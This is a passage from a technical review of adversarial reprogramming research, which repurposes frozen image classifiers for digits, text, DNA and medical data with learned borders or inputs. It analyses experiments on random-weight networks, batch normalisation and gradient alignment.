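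As in the 2018 experiments, CIFAR-10 was harder than digits even though it looks more like ImageNet. AlexNet reached only 46.0% on it, about half its accuracy on either set of digits. This is weak evidence against likeness mattering, because CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST for almost any classifier. Comparing scrambled and unscrambled versions of the same dataset avoids this problem, and in that comparison likeness to ImageNet helped on CIFAR-10.

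Zheng and colleagues also tried to measure likeness directly. They used the accuracy before the program is added, which they called "domain alignment", and found it unrelated to the accuracy afterwards. The accuracies in the "before" columns are all close to the 10% expected from guessing. The confusion matrices, which count how often the network assigned each true digit to each label, show why. With an empty border, the network assigns nearly all the digits to one label or a few, since small digits in the middle of a blank field look much alike.

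But this number is a poor measure of likeness. The label mapping is arbitrary, so a network whose features separated the ten digits perfectly could still score 10% or less by putting them under the wrong labels, such as zeros under "hen" instead of "tench". The scores also lie in a narrow range, from 2.5% to 14.3%, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The finding shows that a network does not have to assign digits to the right labels at the start, but it provides little evidence about whether the two tasks share useful features.

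### What else differs between ImageNet and the digit datasets

The failure of the digit-trained networks shows that a similar subject is not enough, but it doesn't show what is missing. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, while the Chinese digit set has 7,000 images in ten. ImageNet's pictures also vary in colour, texture and layout. A network may need a wide range of detectors to classify them, but only a few to tell ten characters apart. Any of these differences could matter, and the fourteen combinations never vary just one of them. Zheng and colleagues list the number of classes as an open question.

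The networks also differ in size. In CWNet, the receptive field grows to only 16 pixels by the last pooling step (assuming each pooling window moves two units at a time), which is narrower than an MNIST digit. Most of the interaction between the border and the middle of the digit must therefore happen in the fully connected layers. This could make CWNet harder to reprogram, but AlexNet has much wider receptive fields and fails almost as badly after training on the same digits.

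Another possible cause is the blank space around the digits. Zheng and colleagues padded small images with zeros to fill the 224-pixel input. If they also did this when training the digit networks, as their description implies, those networks learned from images whose surroundings were always blank, whereas ImageNet photographs fill the whole frame. Training on blank surroundings would not have taught the later layers to respond usefully to patterns at the edge of the image, where the program has to act.

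Their own explanation is that reprogramming works best when the target task is simple and the function that the network has learned is complex. A large network trained on a small, simple dataset, they argue, still learns a simple function, because many of its layers end up doing nearly the same thing. They base this on other researchers' work and did not measure it in their own networks. (Their main theory concerns how well the gradients of different images agree.)

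### Images made of words and DNA

Elsayed and colleagues took their result with scrambled digits as a sign that reprogramming could work across unrelated kinds of data. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2021), Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues tried it with text and DNA. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018), some of the same researchers had already taken networks that classify surnames letter by letter and made them sort questions by type and Arabic tweets by sentiment.

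Text has no pixels, so an image classifier needs a different kind of program to process it. Neekhara and colleagues gave every word in the vocabulary its own square of coloured pixels and laid the squares side by side, in the order of the text, in a 384-by-384-pixel image. With squares 16 pixels wide, 576 words fit. For DNA, each of the four bases gets a square, and the squares can be larger if the sequences are short. Gradient descent adjusts the colours. Ten ImageNet labels stand for each target class, and the class's score is the highest of the ten.

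In this program, the optimisation determines what every word looks like, whereas a border leaves the digit unchanged. It could give "excellent" and "wonderful" almost the same pattern, and "terrible" a very different one. Some or all of the classification might then happen before the image classifier runs.

Neekhara and colleagues tested this in the supplement to the published version, *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022). They removed the image classifier, averaged the learned squares of all the words in a text, and trained a single linear layer on the average. The next table compares this with three reprogrammed convolutional networks and with the better of two text networks trained from scratch. Yelp and IMDB contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, AG contains news articles in four subjects, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The other two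 datasets contain DNA sequences. The task in Splice is to tell whether a stretch of 60 bases contains either of two kinds of junction between coding and non-coding regions, and the task in H3 is to tell whether a stretch of 500 bases wraps around a certain protein.

| Task | ResNet-50, reprogrammed | Inception V3, reprogrammed | EfficientNet-B4, reprogrammed | Learned squares and a linear layer | Network trained from scratch |
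|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.29% | 89.19% | 93.47% | 89.86% | 95.94% |
| IMDB | 85.60% | 80.67% | 87.26% | 87.75% | 90.02% |
| AG | 89.88% | 89.78% | 90.46% | 91.39% | 92.09% |
| DBPedia | 96.31% | 95.70% | 96.77% | 97.01% | 98.09% |
| Splice | 94.48% | 95.10% | 92.04% | 50.41% | 93.26% |
| H3 | 78.16% | 80.29% | 80.16% | 75.12% | 86.84% |

On IMDB, AG and DBPedia, the linear layer, which uses the learned squares without an image network, beats all three reprogrammed networks. These results therefore don't show that a network trained on photographs has features useful for news articles. Word frequencies alone are enough for such tasks, and Neekhara and colleagues got 88.5% on IMDB and 97.2% on DBPedia with classifiers that used nothing else. On Yelp, two of the image classifiers beat the linear layer by about 3.5 points, so they do contribute something there.

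DNA is a better test because it has only four bases, so counting them gives little information about a sequence. On Splice, the linear layer classified half the sequences correctly, while the reprogrammed networks classified more than 92% correctly. A vision transformer, an image classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 95.31%. It beat the best network trained from scratch by 2 points, a difference of about ten of the 490 test sequences. On H3, the transformer was again the best of the reprogrammed networks, at 82.57%, but the network trained from scratch scored 4 points higher.

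Neekhara and colleagues conclude that the trained image classifier is essential for tasks that depend on the structure of the sequence, but their control experiment doesn't quite establish this. Averaging the squares discards the order of the bases, so the linear layer lacks both the image classifier and any information about position. A linear layer that received the squares in order would show how much the image classifier adds beyond preserving that information. Inception V3 with random weights also scored 91.22% on Splice, only 4 points below the trained version, although the other two convolutional networks fell to about 50% without training.

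The DNA results suggest that the target data need not resemble photographs. The frozen network classifies mosaics of four repeating tiles well, though they contain no objects. But the tiles were optimised, and this may have produced patterns that strongly activate the network's filters. When the input itself is optimised, it can come to resemble photographs in its edges and textures, even if the original data did not.

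### Medical images and brain scans

A border cannot do this, so a case with an ordinary border and unfamiliar data is more informative. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) provide one in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, where they reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers for three medical tasks: grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, identifying types of skin lesion from photographs, and detecting autism from brain activity.

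Each of the 1,034 people in the autism dataset is represented by a 200-by-200 grid of numbers, not a photograph. Each number measures how strongly activity in two brain regions is correlated. Tsai and colleagues put this grid in the middle of a 299-pixel-wide image, surrounded by a border. What looks like an edge or texture in the grid depends partly on the order in which the regions are numbered, so in this respect the grid is like a scrambled image.

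They wanted to reprogram networks whose weights they could not see, so they also estimated the gradient from outputs alone. If f is the loss and W the list of the program's d adjustable numbers, the estimate is

g = (1/q) Σ d · [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)]/β · U_j

Each U_j is a random direction of length one, and β is a small step. The method changes all the program's numbers slightly in a random direction, measures how much the loss changes, and moves towards the directions that lower it. Averaging over more directions gives a better estimate but requires more queries to the network. The autism task used 25 directions (q = 25).

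| Task and network | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Reprogrammed with true gradients | Reprogrammed from outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, ResNet 50 | 51.55% | 52.88% | 72.99% | 70.33% |
| Autism, Inception V3 | 50.20% | 52.10% | 72.30% | 70.10% |
| Retina, ResNet 50 | 73.44% | 76.63% | 80.48% | 79.33% |
| Retina, Inception V3 | 72.10% | 74.20% | 76.42% | 74.33% |
| Skin, ResNet 50 | 72.10% | 76.90% | 82.05% | 81.71% |
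| Skin, Inception V3 | 70.91% | 68.63% | 82.01% | 80.20% |

Reprogramming's advantage over training from scratch is largest on the brain data, at over 20 points. If likeness to photographs were the main source of success, the advantage should be largest on retina and skin images instead. But the baselines on the brain data are suspiciously weak. Always answering "no autism" would be right for 51.4% of the people, so the fine-tuned networks had learned almost nothing, while two methods designed for this dataset reached 65.4% and 69.4%. Those methods are a fairer comparison, and reprogramming beats the better one by about 3.5 points.

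Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed commercial services for the autism task, using only the services' outputs. A service that flags drugs, gore and nudity reached 67.32%, and one with only two labels, safe or unsafe to view at work, reached 65.70%. A traffic-sign model they trained through a Microsoft service reached 67.80% according to their table and 69.15% according to their text. They tested the first two services on only 104 people, too few to rank the source tasks by these figures. The results do show that a source with very few labels can sometimes be enough, at least when the target has only two classes.

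These results don't show how much the frozen network contributes, because Tsai and colleagues did not compare them with those of a linear classifier on the same brain data or a reprogrammed network with random weights. A simple classifier might pick up most of the useful information in the grids, as it does in reviews and news articles.

### What likeness contributes

Likeness to photographs seems to matter very little for reading digits. Scrambling the pixels lowered no network's accuracy by more than 0.6 points, and a network trained on other digits did far worse than one trained on photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 2 to 13 points higher with images that keep their spatial structure than with scrambled ones, though some of this difference is due to convolution and not to anything the network learned from photographs.

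The breadth of the source task may matter more than its subject, but so far the broader tasks have also had more images, more classes and images that fill more of the frame. To separate breadth from these other differences, one could train one copy of AlexNet on 7,000 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and another on 7,000 Chinese digits enlarged to fill the frame, then reprogram both to read MNIST.

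## Does the network have to be trained first?

A network with random weights has no source task and has learned nothing from data, so reprogramming one tests whether training is necessary. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues gave their six network designs random weights, optimised a border for each, and tested the borders on ordinary MNIST digits. Five of the networks reached only 10 to 45% accuracy. The sixth, ResNet V2 50, reached 93.25%, 1.7 points below its trained version.

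Two of the failures look complete. Inception-ResNet V2 scored 11.35% and ResNet V2 152 scored 10.32%. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones and 1,032 are twos, so a network would get exactly these scores by labeling every image a one or every image a two. These borders apparently only raised one label's score above the rest, which a border could do even to a linear model.

The untrained AlexNet and EfficientNet that Zheng and colleagues tried also failed, reading at most 20.5% of MNIST digits.

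Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the network's original task matters for reprogramming, but they had reasons to expect better results from random weights. Theorists had shown that very wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models, and can do tasks without specific trained weights in their middle layers. Other researchers had used random networks to generate images. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that the untrained networks might have failed for a simple reason, such as badly scaled weights. They could not tell whether no good border existed or the optimisation had failed to find one.

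### How bad scaling could defeat a program

Take a plain stack of layers, each with n inputs and n outputs, and random weights with mean zero and variance s²/n. If the inputs to a layer have a mean square of q, each weighted sum has a variance of s²q. The ReLU then replaces the negative half of the sums with zeros, which halves the mean square. After L layers it is

q · (s²/2)^L

The signal keeps its size when s² = 2. The common Glorot initialisation gives s² = 1 in such a layer, so the mean square halves with every layer. After 42 layers, a typical value has shrunk by a factor of 2²¹, or about two million.

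All 1,000 logits are then nearly equal, and the loss stays close to 6.9 for every image. The gradient with respect to the pixels shrinks by the same factor. Adam can partly compensate because it adapts its step sizes to the gradients. But the 2018 loss also included the penalty λ‖W‖², whose gradient does not shrink with depth. In a network like this one, the penalty's gradient would outweigh the gradient from classifying the digits and pull the border back to plain grey.

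Residual networks can fail in the opposite way. Each block adds its output to its input, so if the two are about equally large and unrelated, the mean square doubles with each block. If nothing held them down, typical values would grow by a factor of 256 over the 16 blocks of ResNet 50 and about 34 million over the 50 blocks of ResNet 152. The softmax would then put nearly all the probability on a single label. The accuracy of the untrained ResNets falls with depth, from 93% with 50 layers to 18% with 101 and 10% with 152. This fits a problem that compounds from layer to layer, although Elsayed and colleagues did not measure signal sizes.

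The scale of the weights alone makes a good program harder to find but doesn't rule one out. In a ReLU network with no biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies every logit by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring label stays the same for every image.

### Batch normalisation without training

Inception and ResNet networks have layers that normally control these sizes. A batch normalisation layer takes each channel (the outputs of one filter at all positions) and computes

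γ · (z − m)/√v + β

Here z is a value in the channel, m and v are the channel's mean and variance, and γ and β are trainable numbers that start at 1 and 0. During training, the layer computes m and v from the current batch of images and also keeps running averages of them. After training, it uses the running averages.

Englert and Lazić pointed out that, in the standard software they used, the running mean starts at 0 and the running variance at 1, so the formula reduces to z before any training. The untrained network therefore behaves as if it had no batch normalisation, even though its designers relied on it.

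To make an untrained network's small values large enough for later layers to use, Englert and Lazić ran 50 images of random pixels through it once, while each batch normalisation layer recorded the mean and variance of its inputs. They then froze these statistics along with the weights. Suppose a channel's values on these images average 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Normalisation then turns a value of 0.004 into 1. The procedure uses no photographs, labels or loss, so the network still counts as untrained for the purposes of this section.

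Subtracting the mean may help as much as rescaling. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the outputs for any two images share a component that grows with depth. In very wide layers with random weights and no biases, two perpendicular inputs (a cosine of 0) produce outputs with a cosine of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.98 after 42. Two digits inside the same border are much more alike than perpendicular inputs before they enter the network. Subtracting the mean removes much of what all images share, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences. For digits, the subtraction removes the shared part only approximately, because the recorded means come from random pixels.

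### Reprogramming the normalised networks

Englert and Lazić reprogrammed six untrained designs, four of which also appear in the 2018 experiments. They ran Adam for 20 passes through the MNIST training set and used ImageNet's first ten labels for the digits. They tried a border like the one from 2018, with digits of various sizes, and also a blend:

X_adv = v·I + (1 − v)·P

I is the digit enlarged to fill the input, P is a program of the same size, and v is the weight of the digit. The next table gives test accuracies for a border around a digit that is 9.9% as wide as the image (9.4% in 2018) and for a blend with v = 4.6%. The 2022 figures are averages over five runs, each with new random weights, and standard deviations are in brackets.

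| Network | Untrained, border, 2018 | Untrained but normalised, border, 2022 | Untrained but normalised, blend, 2022 | Trained, border, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 45.4% | 77.3% (11.0) | 90.2% (1.4) | 97.5% |
| Inception V4 | 18.6% | – | – | 96.5% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 11.4% | – | – | 97.4% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 93.3% | 77.1% (2.9) | 88.8% (1.1) | 95.0% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 17.6% | 78.3% (4.8) | 90.9% (0.7) | 96.6% |
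| ResNet V2 152 | 10.3% | 33.6% (25.9) | 72.0% (10.0) | 95.3% |
| ResNet 50, original version | – | 67.2% (15.1) | 91.1% (1.2) | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | – | 88.5% (1.6) | 91.8% (3.0) | – |

With the blend, five of the six networks reached 88.8 to 91.8% accuracy on MNIST, and ResNet V2 152 reached 72.0%. Several network designs can therefore be reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits well even when their weights are random.

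The blend is probably easier to use than the 2018 border. A blended program overlaps the digit everywhere, so unlike a border it can shift the input of every first-layer unit. The digit also covers the whole image instead of less than 1% of it, so many more units respond to it.

In the blend, however, the digit is very faint. A white stroke differs from its black background by only 0.09, compared with the usual 2 on the scale from −1 to 1. If such a small change switches few ReLUs on or off, the network acts almost as a single linear classifier, chosen by the program, for all the digits. A linear classifier can read most MNIST digits. This could explain Englert and Lazić's accuracies, but they did not count how many ReLUs switch.

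The weight of the digit strongly affects accuracy. With the digit weighted at 0.1%, all six networks scored between 10 and 13%, close to guessing. At a weight of 46%, ResNet V2 101 scored 42.9%, while EfficientNet-B0 scored 95.1%. In most designs, the program had to be much stronger than the digit.

The border results can be compared more closely with those from 2018. Accuracy in 2022 was 32 points higher on Inception V3 and 61 points higher on ResNet V2 101, but 16 points lower on ResNet V2 50, so normalisation is unlikely to be the only difference. Elsayed and colleagues optimised the border for the untrained ResNet V2 50 over about 200 passes through the training set, ten times as many as Englert and Lazić, who also kept their first choice of optimiser and learning rate. More optimisation might raise the 2022 accuracies.

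Englert and Lazić also report no runs with the default statistics. Their evidence that these statistics caused the earlier failures is a comparison between two papers that differ in several other ways. The statistics cannot explain every failure, because AlexNet's standard design has no batch normalisation layers between its convolutions. If poor scaling spoiled Zheng and colleagues' untrained AlexNet, the scaling problem must have had another cause.

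The large standard deviations, such as the one for ResNet V2 152, arise mostly because some runs failed outright while others succeeded. Each run used new random weights and a new starting program, so a failure could come from an unsuitable network or an unlucky search. Repeating the search several times on the same random weights, with a new starting program each time, would distinguish these causes.

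The same blend did less well on harder tasks. Accuracy ranged from 69.8 to 77.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and from 42.9 to 75.6% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

### Why random weights can be enough

Englert and Lazić also proved that random weights can be enough in a much simpler setting. Their network has two layers:

N(x) = a₁ relu(w₁·x) + … + a_k relu(w_k·x)

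The input x has d entries, and the hidden layer has k neurons. The entries of each w_j are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1/d, and each a_j is 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. A positive output stands for one class and a negative output for the other.

The task imitates the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST. It starts from a pattern φ whose pixels all have the same magnitude but may be positive or negative. An image of the positive class is a copy of φ in which each pixel flips its sign with probability 1/2 − τ, and an image of the negative class is a copy of −φ with the same flip probability. The images get noisier as τ approaches zero. Englert and Lazić call this a Bernoulli data model.

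A neuron is helpful if a_j(w_j·φ) is positive. Such a neuron either responds to φ and raises the output, or responds to −φ and lowers it. An unhelpful neuron does the reverse. Random weights produce about equal numbers of each, and their effects tend to cancel. The proof constructs a program that silences only the unhelpful neurons.

A network with four neurons shows how this works:

N(x) = relu(x1) − relu(−x2) − relu(x3 + p3) − relu(x4 + p4)

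Let φ be (1, 1, 1, 1). With no program, p3 = p4 = 0, and the output is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1 for φ and 0 − 1 − 0 − 0 = −1 for −φ, so the network puts both images in the negative class. The neurons for x3 and x4 cause the error by lowering the output for φ. Setting p3 = p4 = −1 makes both neurons output 0. The output for φ becomes 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1, while the output for −φ stays at −1, so the network now classifies both images correctly.

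Only two helpful neurons remain, so flipping a single pixel can spoil the answer. For example, the output for (−1, 1, 1, 1) is 0. A wider network has more helpful neurons, so errors in a few of them have less effect.

In the theorem, the program p covers all the pixels, and each neuron depends on all of them. The program gives neuron j the bias b_j if w_j·p = b_j, where b_j is 0 for the helpful neurons and −√(d/u) for the u unhelpful ones. The k neurons therefore give k equations in the d pixel values of p. If k is no greater than d, random weights allow a solution with probability one.

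The expected accuracy approaches 100% as d grows if the other quantities scale with d so that two conditions hold. First, the negative bias that silences neurons must be much larger than the change an image makes to a neuron's input. The bias is about √(2d/k), and an image of length ρ typically changes the input by about ρ/√d, so the images must not be too long. Second, the signal from the helpful neurons, which is proportional to τ, must be much larger than their random errors, which are proportional to 1/√k. A wider network can therefore classify noisier images. For example, if k grows like √d, then ρ must grow more slowly than d^(3/4), and τ must shrink more slowly than d^(−1/4).

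This theorem explains how random weights can be useful, but it doesn't cover the networks in the experiments. The first layer of Inception V3 has more units than input values, which violates the theorem's width condition. The construction also requires knowing the weights and φ, whereas the experiments used gradient descent.

### When training makes reprogramming fail

In the same simple setting, long training can remove the variety that a program depends on. Englert and Lazić prove this for two-class source tasks whose images are "orthogonally separable", meaning that any two images of the same class have a positive dot product and any two images of different classes have a dot product of zero or less.

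They assume training by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two mild conditions on the initial weights. As training continues forever, each neuron's weights come to point in one of two directions, v₊ or v₋, or become negligible compared with the others. These directions are the ones that best pick out the positive and the negative class. However many neurons the network started with, its output ends up proportional to

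relu(v₊·x) − relu(v₋·x)

For example, suppose that training has left the network relu(x1) − relu(x2). The target task is to give (−1, 1) a positive output and (1, −1) a negative one. With a program (p1, p2), the outputs are

relu(p1 − 1) − relu(p2 + 1) for the image (−1, 1)

relu(p1 + 1) − relu(p2 − 1) for the image (1, −1)

The first output is positive only if p1 exceeds p2 by more than 2, and the second is negative only if p2 exceeds p1 by more than 2. No program can meet both conditions. The network has one detector for each class and no spare ones to switch to.

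For the Bernoulli task, the general result is an upper limit on accuracy, which holds for every program:

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · exp(−2dτ² cos²α)

Here α is the angle between v₊ − v₋ and φ. The limit applies when the label mapping makes these two directions disagree. With d = 10,000, τ = 0.1 and cos α = −0.3, the exponential is about 0.00000002, so no program can do noticeably better than guessing.

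The theorem rules out a single mapping that works for every possible φ, but not a mapping chosen after seeing the task. In the small example, swapping the two labels solves the task without a program, because the network already separates the images with the labels reversed. The limit is also weak for most patterns. If φ is random, cos²α is typically around 1/d, which cancels the d in the exponent and leaves a limit close to 100% when τ is small. A network with two detectors might still fail on such a pattern, but this formula doesn't prove that it will.

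ImageNet is far from meeting these conditions. Two photographs of the same kind of dog, one against snow and the other at night, can easily have a negative dot product. ImageNet networks have many layers and 1,000 classes, and their training stops after finite time. Networks trained on photographs have also been the easiest to reprogram in experiments so far. The theorem more closely resembles the failure of networks trained on Chinese digits, which Zheng and colleagues also attribute to an overly simple learned function. But those networks were deeper and had ten classes, and nobody has shown that the theorem's assumptions hold for them. Englert and Lazić left an experimental test of long training to future work.

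### Training only the biases

A program acts as a set of first-layer biases, so experiments that train biases while keeping random weights fixed are relevant here. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) took networks with one hidden layer, froze the random weights on both sides of it, and trained only the layer's biases. Because the output weights were also frozen, this is closer to reprogramming than to training a new last layer.

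A network with random weights and suitably chosen biases can provably approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs, with probability as close to one as desired, if its hidden layer is wide enough. The proof starts with an ordinary small network that approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will contain, by chance, a near copy of every neuron in that network. Strongly negative biases then switch off all the other neurons.

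Finding the copies by chance requires an enormously wide network. A neuron that connects 784 pixels to ten outputs has 794 weights. If each weight had a one-in-ten chance of being close enough, a match would take about 10^794 attempts on average. Williams and colleagues stress that their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude and only establishes that some finite width is enough.

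The result from Williams and colleagues doesn't carry over directly to a program, even one that covers the whole image. It requires a separate bias for every neuron, in a network that can be far wider than the input dimension. A program with d adjustable values can set at most d biases independently, which is why Englert and Lazić limit the width to the input dimension. The theorem therefore shows that a network with random weights contains enough useful neurons, but not that a program can select them.

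In their experiments, much narrower networks worked. One network with 32,000 hidden neurons learned seven tasks, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and several sets of characters from other scripts. It used the same random weights for all seven and a different set of 32,000 biases for each. A fully trained network of the same size, with about 25 million adjustable numbers, was significantly better only on Kuzushiji-MNIST.

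In another experiment, Williams and colleagues tested silencing on its own. They took random networks with 10,000 hidden neurons and trained either the biases or a mask that switches each neuron fully on or off. On MNIST, the biases reached 93.4% and the masks 91.9%, averaged over five runs. The masks left about 4,500 neurons on. Choosing which random neurons to use is therefore enough to classify most digits, and finer adjustment of the biases adds 1.5 points. The two methods chose partly different neurons, though the overlap was greater than expected by chance.

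In one of their tests, they trained the biases of recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as inputs, to generate a repeating wave. This failed when the frozen random weights were below a certain size, whereas networks with trainable weights succeeded at any initial size they tried. A bias can change the slope at which a neuron responds, but it cannot make the neuron's weights larger. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so a program can turn weak signals off but cannot amplify them. The result supports the suspicion that poor scaling hurt the untrained networks of 2018, although the task and the network were quite different.

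### Prompts for random transformers

Two theoretical papers from 2026 extend the idea to transformers. These networks process a sequence of items, such as the words in a text, and let each item affect how the network processes the others. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* studies soft prompts, which are lists of freely adjustable numbers placed before the input. Like a program, a soft prompt is the same for every input and does not change the network's weights.

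The paper proves that for any function with a certain degree of smoothness, a transformer with random weights almost surely has a soft prompt that makes it approximate that function. Longer prompts give better approximations, and the prompt's length, the size of its numbers and the width of the network trade off against each other. An image border has a fixed number of pixels and a fixed range of values, so it cannot grow as a prompt can to meet a target accuracy.

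Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove that a random transformer can almost surely simulate every transformer in a given class if its input embedding is suitable and large enough. The embedding is the rule that turns each input item into a list of numbers. Changing it gives more freedom than adding a border because each item can be encoded differently, as with the learned squares of pixels for words and DNA bases. Liu and colleagues tested their theory on matching parentheses and multi-step reasoning, not on images. They suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may come from how it represents its input rather than from its learned weights.

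### What training adds

For MNIST, training is not strictly necessary. An untrained ResNet V2 50 demonstrated this in 2018, and the normalised networks show that the result was not a fluke. Much of the benefit of training probably comes from better conditioning, which means that signals neither vanish nor explode on their way to the output and still differ between digits when they arrive.

Conditioning probably doesn't explain all of the benefit of training. An AlexNet trained on Chinese digits can classify those digits, so their signals must reach its output in usable form. Yet Zheng and colleagues got far worse results on MNIST with this network than with an AlexNet trained on photographs. The digit-trained network's signals may be well conditioned only for digits on a blank background, but the simpler explanation is that training on photographs gave AlexNet a greater variety of useful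 detectors.

The exact method of training on photographs seems to matter less. The adversarially trained Inception V3 that Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed did as well on MNIST as the standard version, at 97.5%. But this is a single comparison between two similar networks. Both classify about 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so they may well have learned much the same features.

Trained networks are also clearly more accurate than untrained ones. With a border, Inception V3 misclassified 2.5% of digits after training on photographs and 22.7% with normalised random weights. The blend reduced the untrained network's errors to 9.8%. The difference could be due to useful features, but it could also be due to longer optimisation, since the trained network's border was optimised over about 400 passes through the digits and the untrained network's programs over 20.

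One way to separate the effect of learned features from that of conditioning would be to shuffle a trained network's weights within each layer, reset its batch normalisation statistics, and reprogram it. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the learned filters. CIFAR-10 would be a better target than MNIST because scrambling its pixels lowers accuracy, which suggests that learned features matter more for it. Neither Elsayed and colleagues nor Englert and Lazić report results for untrained networks on CIFAR-10, so the evidence for conditioning comes mainly from tasks that may need few learned features.

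## Can anyone predict when reprogramming will work?

To find out whether reprogramming works on a network, researchers have so far optimised a program for it and counted the errors. A good explanation should let them identify promising networks in advance. Zheng and colleagues looked for a predictor in the gradients that drive the optimisation. Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021), in *Voice2Series*, looked for one in the distance between a network's responses to its own data and to the new data.

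### The first-order model

Zheng and colleagues worked out how far the loss could fall if its slopes never changed. For each digit i, let g_i be the list of slopes of its loss with respect to the border values, starting from a grey border. Let g be the average of these lists over all the digits. A border that differs from grey by δ then has an average loss of about

L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ·g

Each entry of δ must lie between −1 and 1. Border value j contributes δ_j·g_j to the sum, which is lowest when δ_j is 1 or −1, whichever has the opposite sign to g_j. The best program is therefore −sign(g), and it lowers the loss by

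‖g‖₁ = |g_1| + … + |g_d|

where d is the number of border values. With two border values and g = (0.3, −0.2), for example, the best program is (−1, 1), and the loss falls by 0.5.

This sum grows with the number of border values. It also grows when different digits' gradients agree, because slopes of opposite sign cancel in the average. Zheng and colleagues measure the agreement with the gradient alignment:

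r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖g_i‖₁)

The value of r is 0 if the gradients cancel completely and 1 if nothing cancels. Suppose one digit's gradient is (1, 1) and another's is (1, −1). Lowering the first border value reduces the loss on both digits, but lowering the second reduces it on one and raises it on the other. The average gradient is (1, 0), so r = 1/2.

This example contradicts Zheng and colleagues' claim that orthogonal gradients suffice for r = 1, from which they conclude that alignment should be high when there are many dimensions, because random directions are then nearly orthogonal. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but r is below 1 because their second values have opposite signs. The paper's example, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), gives r = 1 only because the two gradients involve different border values. In general, r is 1 only if no border value has slopes of opposite sign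 for different digits. For n random, unrelated gradients of similar size, r is about 1/√n however many dimensions there are, or about 0.03 for 1,000 digits.

The assumption of constant slopes also doesn't match the optimisation well. If the slopes were constant, every border value would move straight to −1 or 1, which takes 200 steps at Zheng and colleagues' step size of 0.005. They took 10,000 steps and recomputed the gradient at each one. With constant slopes, r would also stay the same, but in their experiments it often changed a great deal.

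### Larger borders

The model predicts that larger borders will work better. To test this, Zheng and colleagues confined the program to a square of 64 or 128 pixels around the digit, or let it fill the whole 224-pixel image.

| Width of the square | Adjustable numbers | AlexNet on MNIST | EfficientNet on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 9,936 | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| 128 pixels | 46,800 | 84.6% | 84.0% |
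| 224 pixels | 148,176 | 90.1% | 90.6% |

Elsayed and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018. With programs that covered 5%, 24% and 55% of the pixels, the classifier correctly read 83%, 95% and 96% of MNIST digits, respectively.

These results are consistent with the model, but also with almost any other account, because a large border can do whatever a small one can if its outer pixels stay grey. How quickly the benefit shrinks is more informative. In the 2018 figures, going from 5% to 24% of the pixels raised accuracy by 12 points, while going from 24% to 55% raised it by only one. This is partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Pixels far from the digit may also matter less, because the network combines them with the digit only in later layers. Input size cannot explain why the fourteen combinations of network, source task and target task turned out so differently, because it was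 the same for all of them in the main experiments.

### Alignment before and after

The remaining factor is alignment, which Zheng and colleagues measured as r at the start and end of the optimisation. The table gives the ranges of r for the twelve combinations in which the target task was reading digits.

| Source task | Accuracy after reprogramming | r at the start | r at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
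| ImageNet | 90–98% | 0.18–0.29 | 0.19–0.21 |
| MNIST | 45–49% | 0.15–0.16 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Chinese digits | 19–22% | 0.92–0.93 | 0.05 |
| None (random weights) | 9–29% | 0.04–0.07 | 0.03–0.06 |

Over all fourteen combinations, r at the end has a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The correlation between r at the start and accuracy is not significant. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to two outliers, the networks trained on Chinese digits, which had by far the highest alignment at the start and then failed. Without those two, the correlation between initial alignment and accuracy is 0.87 for the other ten combinations in the table. Initial alignment is therefore somewhat informative, but choosing the network with the highest value would have meant choosing one that failed.

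Englert and Lazić objected that the correlation at the end is unsurprising, and that it is unclear how anyone could use it for prediction. The accuracy is already known by the time r is available.

Success may cause the high alignment. Neither paper makes this argument, but it follows from the cross-entropy loss. An image's gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the right answer approaches one. A successful border therefore leaves only a few large gradients, which cancel less completely than many would. If m images had unrelated gradients of equal size and the rest had zero gradient, r would be about 1/√m.

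Of the 1,000 test images, the ImageNet-trained AlexNet misclassified 28 Chinese digits, and 1/√28 is 0.19, which matches the measured alignment. The AlexNet trained on Chinese digits misclassified 782 MNIST digits, which gives an estimate of 0.04, against a measured 0.05. The estimate is less accurate for the ImageNet-trained AlexNet on MNIST, where it gives 0.10 against a measured 0.19. Still, alignment and accuracy would rise together in this way even if the gradients had no tendency to point in the same direction.

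The experiments with smaller borders also show that accuracy can vary widely at the same alignment. AlexNet with the 64-pixel square read 76.5% of MNIST digits, although its alignment r was only 0.07 at the end. CWNet, trained on MNIST and reprogrammed to read Chinese digits, had almost twice that alignment but read only 45.3% of them.

### Why high alignment at the start can mislead

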